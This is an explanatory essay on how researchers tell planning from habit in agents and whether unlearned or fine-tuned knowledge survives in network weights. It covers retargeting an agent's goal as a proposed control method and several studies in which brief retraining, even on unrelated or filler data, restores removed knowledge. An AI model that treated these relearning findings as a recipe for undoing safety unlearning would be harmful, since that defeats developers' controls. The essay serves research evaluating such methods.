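Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say an agent cannot adapt everywhere after a local change without an internal world model. That depends on what counts as a world model. An agent could store a route from every place to each end point, along with the route's length. In the example above, it would then only have to compare 1 × 0.97¹⁰ with 2 × 0.97²⁰ to turn round at the right moment. It would pass the test without simulating any steps, but it would fail if a third end point appeared.

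### The two-step task and its imitators

The LoCA test draws on neuroscience, where researchers had long used changes in reward to detect planning in people and animals. The best-known example is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In a simplified version, the player chooses left or right. Left usually leads to place X and right to place Y, but sometimes the opposite happens. One place is more likely to give a reward than the other, and which one it is changes from time to time.

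Trials with an unusual outcome distinguish a simple model-free learner from a planner. Suppose the player chooses left, unexpectedly arrives at Y and wins. A simple model-free learner chooses left again because a reward followed that choice. A planner raises its estimate of Y's value and switches to right, which usually leads to Y.

| What happened after choosing left | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
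|---|---|---|
| X, reward | Left | Left |
| X, no reward | Right | Right |
| Y, reward | Left | Right |
| Y, no reward | Right | Left |

In 2018, Wang and colleagues gave a version of this task to one of their meta-trained recurrent networks, which learn within an episode while their weights stay fixed. They had trained the network with a model-free algorithm, but its choices followed the planner's pattern. They took this as a sign that model-free training can produce a model-based learner.

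Akam, Costa and Dayan had warned in 2015 that the pattern can appear without planning. A player with enough practice could learn four habits: go left after a win at X or a loss at Y, and go right after a win at Y or a loss at X. These habits match the planner's choice in every row of the table. The player never has to consider where left and right lead, because practice has built that into the habits.

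Wang and colleagues' network had this kind of long experience, and its inputs included what it needed to follow the habits. Its choices are therefore good evidence that it had learned the task's structure, but weak evidence that it planned during each trial. Swapping the usual destinations, so that left now leads to Y, can help tell planning from habit. A planner that updates its model would change its choices after a few trials, while a player with fixed habits would keep going the wrong way. But a network that had encountered such swaps in training could have learned another set of habits for them.

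### Changing the goal and keeping the search

An agent could also separate its goal from the process that finds ways to reach it. In a route planner, for example, the user types in a new destination, and the same search finds a new route without learning anything. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed using such a separation to control advanced AI, an approach he called retargeting the search. If training produces a general search process that takes a goal as an input, and researchers can find where the system represents that goal, they could replace the goal and leave the search unchanged.

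Critics objected that the best systems for a given task are unlikely to have a search that works equally well for any goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, combines a general search with rules of thumb for judging whether a move helps to win, and with stored tables of endgame results. If its goal were instead to own as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, it could still search, but its rules of thumb would be misleading and its tables would be useless. Building equally good rules and tables for the new goal might take as much learning as the originals did.

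Defenders of the idea replied that this applies mainly to specialised systems. They argued that a system able to handle many unfamiliar tasks has to be more general, and that pursuing the right goal inefficiently might be good enough. The critics expected even a general system to be much better at some goals than at others, which would matter if it had to compete with systems that nobody had retargeted.

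The disagreement affects how to interpret adaptation speed. A retargeted Stockfish would play toward the new goal immediately, but badly, and would improve slowly as it acquired new rules of thumb. A researcher who measured only how long it took to play well could wrongly conclude that it had no reusable search. Its first moves after the change would be better evidence of search if they already served the new goal in ways that required looking several moves ahead.

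### A small agent with goal-specific weights

The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to retarget a real agent. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, and earn rewards for a long series of achievements.

The researchers first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations. Linear probes predicted likely goals accurately, but so did probes that saw only the game's raw observations. In Craftax, the player's surroundings and possessions often make the sensible next goal obvious. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found did not change the agent's goal.

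*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals. The failed interventions are stronger evidence for this than the probes, because an agent could represent a goal even if an observer could also work it out from the screen. Other methods might still find or change such a representation. The post cites a 2023 study by Mini and colleagues in which changing an internal feature did redirect an agent in a maze.

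In the second approach, the researchers looked for goals in the weights. They fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. They then transferred only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent, was enough for the original agent to do as well at the new goal as the fine-tuned copy.

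This is weaker evidence that the agent keeps its goals in separate parts than it looks, because the fine-tuning procedure heavily penalised changes to the weights and so favoured solutions that change few of them. Most of the goals were also things the agent had already learned to do in the ordinary game. Strengthening an existing habit, such as attacking any cow in view, could take few changes even if the agent had no separate place for its goal.

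The researchers favour an explanation of this kind, in which the agent has reflexes that depend on the goal and fine-tuning adjusts the strength of each. They found no common set of weights that they could direct at any goal, and no long-term reasoning that they could redirect. They call the evidence inconclusive on whether the transplanted weights evaluate actions with respect to a goal or simply trigger them.

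An agent can also plan ahead without having an obvious way to change its goal. *Searching for Goals* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and Bush and colleagues (2025) on another agent trained without a built-in model. They found that it plans many moves ahead by searching both forwards and backwards, but its environment did not allow a test of retargeting. Such a test would need a task with many possible goals, including some left out of training. Researchers could then write one of the left-out goals into the agent and check whether it took a long route that no existing reflex would produce.

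## Relearning and dormant knowledge

A learner may also master something quickly because it knew it before. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), used this to measure what he had kept of lists he could no longer recite. Someone who needs 20 trials to learn a list and 12 to relearn it later has saved 8 trials, or 40 per cent of the original work. In general,

savings = (L − Lₜ) ÷ L

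where L is the effort of first learning and Lₜ is the effort of relearning after time *t*.

Ebbinghaus tested only himself. He memorised lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, then relearned them after intervals of up to 31 days. Relearning took 58 per cent less work after 19 minutes, about a third less after a day and about a fifth less after a month.

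Savings measure memory of a particular list only if nothing else makes the second session easier. Ebbinghaus observed that practice with one range of ideas can help with similar ones. Nonsense syllables reduce this problem because they have little connection to what the learner already knows. Murre and Chessa (2023) point out in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* that people also get better at the procedure itself. Ebbinghaus practised it for a long time before he started the real experiment.

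Murre and Chessa also work out what the size of a saving means. Suppose memory strength grows at a steady rate *v* during study, and a fraction *f* of it remains after the delay. The first session builds a strength of vL. Relearning starts from fvL and adds vLₜ to reach the same strength, so

vL = fvL + vLₜ, which gives f = (L − Lₜ) ÷ L

If learning is steady, savings equal the fraction of knowledge that remains, whatever standard the learner has to reach. That assumption fits Ebbinghaus's data well, but neural networks seldom learn at a steady rate. Suppose a network's error halves every 10 steps. Reducing it from 1 to 1/16 takes 40 steps, and a network that starts with an error of 1/2 takes 30, a saving of 25 per cent. If the target is 1/256, the same head start saves only 10 of 80 steps, or 12.5 per cent. A saving of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a network has kept half of what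 it knew.

### Restoring items without retraining them

Relearning some old material can also bring back other old material that the learner has not practised again. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a small network 100 random pairings of ten-bit inputs with ten-bit outputs. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. Retraining on only ten old pairs had nearly the same effect on the other 90.

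The pairs were random, so the retrained ones contained no information about the rest. The explanation is that every weight had helped to store many pairs, and retraining on some of them pushed the weights back towards their old values.

Retraining a network on one forgotten example can improve or worsen its answer to another. Suppose a network with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned that the input (1, 0) gives 1 and the input (1, 1) gives 2, so both weights are 1. If later training lowers w₁ to 0, both answers are too low by 1, and retraining on the first example alone corrects them both. But if later training raises w₁ to 2 and lowers w₂ to −1, the first answer is too high and the second too low, so retraining on the first example makes the second answer worse. If later training moves the weights in a random direction, a little retraining on the first example improves the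 second answer in three cases out of four.

For a network without hidden neurons and with random inputs of 0 and 1, Hinton and Plaut calculated that a small amount of retraining on one pair improves another by a quarter as much as retraining on that pair directly. With 50 of the 100 pairs retrained, the expected improvement in an unretrained pair, relative to a retrained one, is

(50 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

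The effect fades as retraining continues. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) studies the same effect, measuring it as the fall in error on one set of old associations after the network relearns another set.

Some of the improvement might not come from memory. Training on five new pairs may have pulled all the network's outputs towards those five answers, and training on any varied set of pairs could correct that. Hinton and Plaut did not report a comparison with 50 pairs the network had never learned, which would have measured this effect.

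### Machine unlearning and the right control

Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. A developer trains the model further so that it no longer produces certain material, such as private data, while trying to preserve its other abilities. If the model then relearns the material in a few training steps, the developer may only have hidden the knowledge.

Whether relearning in a few steps counts as fast depends on the control. The right control is a network with the same design and training, except that it never saw the material. An untrained network is a poor control because any capable language model would learn even new text faster. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that retraining a large language model without the material is prohibitively expensive, so most studies use indirect measures.

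Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, could train the control because they used small models. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. The control was trained only on the English. In a second setting, they trained a model on arithmetic and English text, then set out to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The control for this setting was trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division.

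Lee and colleagues first tested an ideal form of unlearning that copies the control's behaviour. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. The control was the teacher for two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match the control almost exactly. They then trained all three networks on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from random weights learned at nearly the same speed as the control, while the one that started from the bilingual model learned much faster. The same happened with multiplication and division.

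All three networks behaved almost identically beforehand, so tests of their answers would hardly have distinguished them. Poorly chosen learning rates are unlikely to explain the difference in recovery, because the researchers tried several and compared the networks using the rate at which each recovered the most.

The bilingual model must therefore have kept something useful in its weights, but this may not all have been knowledge of Korean. The model had trained on twice as much text as the control, and learning two languages may have made it better at learning any other language. Testing a model pretrained on English and Finnish, and then matched to the control in the same way, would show how much of the advantage was specific to Korean.

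### Distilling an unlearned model

In practice, developers don't have a control model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also tested three existing unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on unwanted text and lowers it on the rest. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text. Representation misdirection pushes the model's activations for unwanted text in a random direction.

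Models treated with any of these methods relearned quickly. When the researchers distilled the treated models into networks with random weights, the students relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the control. This effect was weaker for representation misdirection in arithmetic. The teacher in that case still solved 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3 per cent after maximum entropy, and it had lost more of its addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well if the teacher has a poor balance between forgetting the targeted skills and keeping the others.

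They also tried destroying only part of the old weights. Before distillation, they replaced the unlearned model's weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α determines how much of the old weights is lost. The networks relearned more slowly as α increased. For Korean, a value of 0.2 already had a noticeable effect, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. This gradual change is good evidence that the head start came from the old weights, because destroying more of them removed more of it.

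### Collapse and recovery in larger models

Xu and colleagues tested larger language models, including Yi-6B, which has about 6 billion weights. They trained it to unlearn program code and abstracts of scientific papers in 100 successive requests, then briefly retrained it on all the removed material. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent when the unlearning method was to train on random labels. Before unlearning, it scored 78.9 on the material to be removed and 65.5 on material it was supposed to keep.

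| Learning rate of unlearning | Removed material, after unlearning | Removed material, after relearning | Other material, after unlearning | Other material, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.4 | 80.5 | 0.7 | 65.3 |
| 0.000005 | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

All three models seemed equally damaged after unlearning, yet two recovered completely. Measuring their activations before relearning could have given some indication of this. With gradient ascent, a method that trains the model to do worse on the removed text, accuracy also collapsed at all three learning rates. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average activations had moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. The distance was about 10 and 12 at the two lower learning rates and 133 at the highest. Relearning reduced the first two distances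 to about 2 and 1, but the third remained above 100.

The researchers conclude that the lower learning rates had suppressed knowledge without erasing it. That is clearly true of the models' general ability to predict text, since their performance on the other material also collapsed and returned. The evidence is weaker for knowledge of the removed documents. The models relearned from those same documents, which may be why they ended with higher accuracy than they had at the start. The experiment had no control model that had never seen the documents, and such a model might have scored just as well after the same training.

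The model that failed to recover is equally weak evidence of successful removal. It could no longer predict ordinary text either, so it was probably too broadly damaged to relearn anything in the time available.

Researchers have found it difficult to make unlearning hard to reverse while leaving other abilities intact. Xu and colleagues came closest with a method that changes only the most influential weights. In one test, accuracy on the removed material fell from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent and rose only to 31.5 after training on unrelated data. Accuracy on other material also fell, from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is reasonable because training on unrelated data is a mild test. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the removed material was enough to restore performance.

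### Recovery of names missing from the retraining data

If a model recovers knowledge that was not in the retraining data and that it could not have guessed, that knowledge must have been in its weights. Invented facts are useful for testing this. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They started with a language model that had learned the whole set, made it unlearn ten authors, and tested whether it could still give those authors' full names.

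The researchers then trained the model on one of two kinds of question. Some asked for other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born, and others asked for the full names of different authors. Training on the second kind restored more of the missing names with all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, it restored names after only a few steps, while training on questions about the same authors restored none even after many.

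The questions about different authors did not contain the missing names, so the model could not have learned the names from them. The questions about the same authors did contain the names, which makes their weak effect more surprising. One explanation is that unlearning had mostly blocked a way of answering, such as starting a sentence with the author's full name. Training on that form with other authors would then have removed the block, allowing the model to produce the stored names again. A further result fits this explanation: when Yoon and colleagues rephrased the material in many forms before unlearning it, the model recovered much less.

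They attribute the effect to similar syntax. Their main measure counts how many characters must change to turn one sentence into the other, so it also reflects shared words. The two sets of questions may have differed in both syntax and shared words.

An earlier benchmark had found that recovery depends on topic, with closely related text restoring more than loosely related text or filler. Yoon and colleagues attribute much of this ranking to unequal amounts of training. The benchmark trained the model on each dataset for one pass, so larger datasets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of steps for every dataset and recorded the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

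Deeb and Roger (2024) applied the principle behind Hinton and Plaut's experiment to language models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, which direct relearning cannot explain because the retraining did not include the tested facts.

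### Erasure in networks with readable weights

Researchers can't simply read a large language model's weights to check whether a fact is still there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks whose weights can be read this way. The input is a row of switches, and the network should answer yes if all the switches in at least one of several groups are on. Each group stands for a concept that a researcher might want to erase. Some neurons learn large positive weights for the switches in particular groups, and others cancel false positives.

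Kodama and colleagues erased a group in three ways. With gradient ascent, they trained the network to get that group wrong. With the task-vector method, they fine-tuned a copy of the network on the group and then moved the original weights in the opposite direction. With distillation, they trained a new network on the old one's answers for the remaining groups. They adjusted each method until the network recognised nothing from the erased group but still recognised the others.

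They then counted how many epochs of retraining the network needed to recognise 80 per cent of examples from the erased group, up to a limit of 60 epochs. The table gives the medians for groups that share no switches.

| Erasure method | Retrained on erased group | Retrained on all groups | Retrained on other groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) |
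| Distillation | 17 | All runs failed | All runs failed |

Gradient ascent and the task vector barely changed the direction of the weights that encoded the erased group. The distilled networks' weights did not resemble the originals in this way. With the distilled networks as the control, the savings are (17 − 7) ÷ 17, or 59 per cent, after gradient ascent and 41 per cent after the task vector. Among these networks, those whose weights still visibly encoded the erased group relearned it faster.

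The control is imperfect because all examples of the erased group have the answer yes, so a network trained only on them could reach 80 per cent by answering yes more readily. The distilled networks also failed to learn the group from the full dataset, which contained the necessary examples. Kodama and colleagues suggest that these networks had arranged their weights around the other groups, leaving little room for another. Lack of room also seems to have slowed the distributed addition networks of Sager and colleagues, so spare capacity may explain part of the difference.

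To find out how recovery happens, Kodama and colleagues measured what fraction of the weight change during retraining lay along the line of the weight change during erasure. After task-vector erasure, the averages ranged from 0.91 to 1, even when the retraining data left out the erased group. For a group of four switches, two random directions would give about 0.42 on average. Retraining therefore seems to have largely retraced the path of erasure rather than drifted at random.

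Some of this agreement may come from the task. All the switches in a group play the same role, so any training that strengthens a neuron's response to the group should change its weights by similar amounts. Comparing these weight changes with those in networks that had never learned the group would show how much of the agreement depends on the old encoding.

### Fine-tuning as a thin addition

If unlearning often leaves knowledge in place, ordinary fine-tuning may too. Jain and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They compiled some transformers from short programs, so they knew what each part computed, and trained others on strings generated by artificial grammars. One task was to count how often a symbol appeared. They then fine-tuned the networks on a different task, such as counting another symbol.

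Fine-tuning changed the networks' behaviour but usually preserved the original computation. It tended to add a small transformation on top, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Linear probes could still recover the original answer from the activations, and removing a few neurons could bring back the old behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks on the first task again, the networks took less time to regain the ability than networks without it took to learn it.

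This is one of the clearest cases in which fast relearning correctly indicated a surviving mechanism, because other evidence had also located the mechanism. But the networks were small, and wrappers may be typical only of fairly light fine-tuning. The collapse of Yi-6B at the highest learning rate shows that further training can also do lasting damage.

### Known and unknown facts

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) compared how quickly a model learns new facts and facts it already knows. Before fine-tuning a version of Google's PaLM 2, they tested it on each fact many times with different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and divided the known facts by how reliably it answered correctly.

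They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones substantially more slowly. As it fitted them, it also gave more wrong answers about previously known facts outside the fine-tuning data. Stopping early avoided most of this harm, because at that stage the model had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

One would expect this difference in speed if fine-tuning on a known fact mainly makes stored knowledge easier to reach. However, the two sets of facts were not matched. The model could already answer some questions about the known facts, so it had less to learn. The unknown facts may also have concerned more obscure people and places, whose names the model rarely saw in pretraining, and that alone could have slowed it down. Some of the unknown facts might even have been in the weights but not retrievable with the prompts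 the researchers tried.

### The superficial alignment claim

A much broader version of the idea concerns the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Raters judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of comparisons. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45 to 76 per cent.

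"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. This resembles defining a model's capabilities as what it can do after brief fine-tuning, since both treat what a few examples can bring out as something the model already had.

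Style affects raters' judgments. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT impressed raters but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT in factual accuracy and other abilities. This supports the claim that fine-tuning teaches style more easily than knowledge. It also weakens the evidence from *LIMA*, because high ratings don't establish that the model had the abilities.

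In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured performance on tests that have correct answers. Models kept improving on tasks such as mathematics and coding as the number of fine-tuning examples grew, roughly following a power law. Fine-tuned models could also learn facts from after their pretraining cutoff and use them in reasoning. A thousand examples may be enough for a good conversational style but not for these tasks.

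Small datasets can also have large effects on reasoning. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on about 800 worked solutions and greatly improved its results on competition mathematics. The same solutions helped an older Qwen1.5 model of the same size far less. Since the models had the same size and fine-tuning data, the difference probably came from their earlier training. That training could have supplied mathematical knowledge, practice at step-by-step reasoning, or a generally better starting point for learning, but the comparison doesn't show which.

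*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the number of examples with a measure closer to code length, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance using the model. For tasks such as translation and mathematical reasoning, a few kilobytes were often enough. But getting the strongest results from a model that had only been pretrained could require a program gigabytes long, and further training reduced this length by several orders of magnitude. Pretraining can therefore supply most of what a task needs but leave it hard to access, in which case it is misleading to call the later training superficial.

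### Matching the controls to the explanation

The experiments with Korean and with invented authors show why the choice of control matters. An unlearned model may relearn Korean quickly because it retains some Korean, because it has learned a related language, or because it learns languages quickly in general. Suppose four models need these hypothetical numbers of steps to reach the same loss on Korean:

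| Earlier training | Steps to learn Korean |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| English | 500 |
| English and Japanese | 300 |
| English and Korean, then unlearning of Korean | 50 |

The unlearned model needs 97.5 per cent fewer steps than the untrained network, but the English model, which has never seen Korean, also needs 75 per cent fewer. The model trained on English and Japanese is a closer match because it has had as much training as the unlearned model and knows a language with grammar similar to Korean's. The unlearned model still needs 83 per cent fewer steps than that model, and this figure best supports a claim that some knowledge of Korean survived.

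If the unlearned model had needed 500 steps, like the English model, a loss of plasticity during unlearning could have hidden a real speedup from remaining knowledge of Korean. Comparing how quickly the two models learn a language neither has seen, such as Finnish, would help check for this.

Testing individual facts allows a better design, because the control facts can be in the same network. A researcher could invent 200 authors, choose 100 at random, teach a model facts about those 100 and then make it unlearn them. The model would then learn about all 200 in the same training run. Its general learning ability would be the same for both halves, and the random choice would make the facts equally obscure on average, unlike the known and unknown facts in the study by Gekhman and colleagues. If the model learned about the 100 previously taught authors faster, it had very probably kept something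 specific about them.

Equal speed would be harder to interpret, because unlearning might have made those authors harder to learn, cancelling out the benefit of whatever knowledge remained. In that case, the researcher could retrain another copy of the unlearned model on 50 of the removed authors and test it on the other 50. The model's score on the 100 authors it had never learned would show how often it guesses a name correctly.
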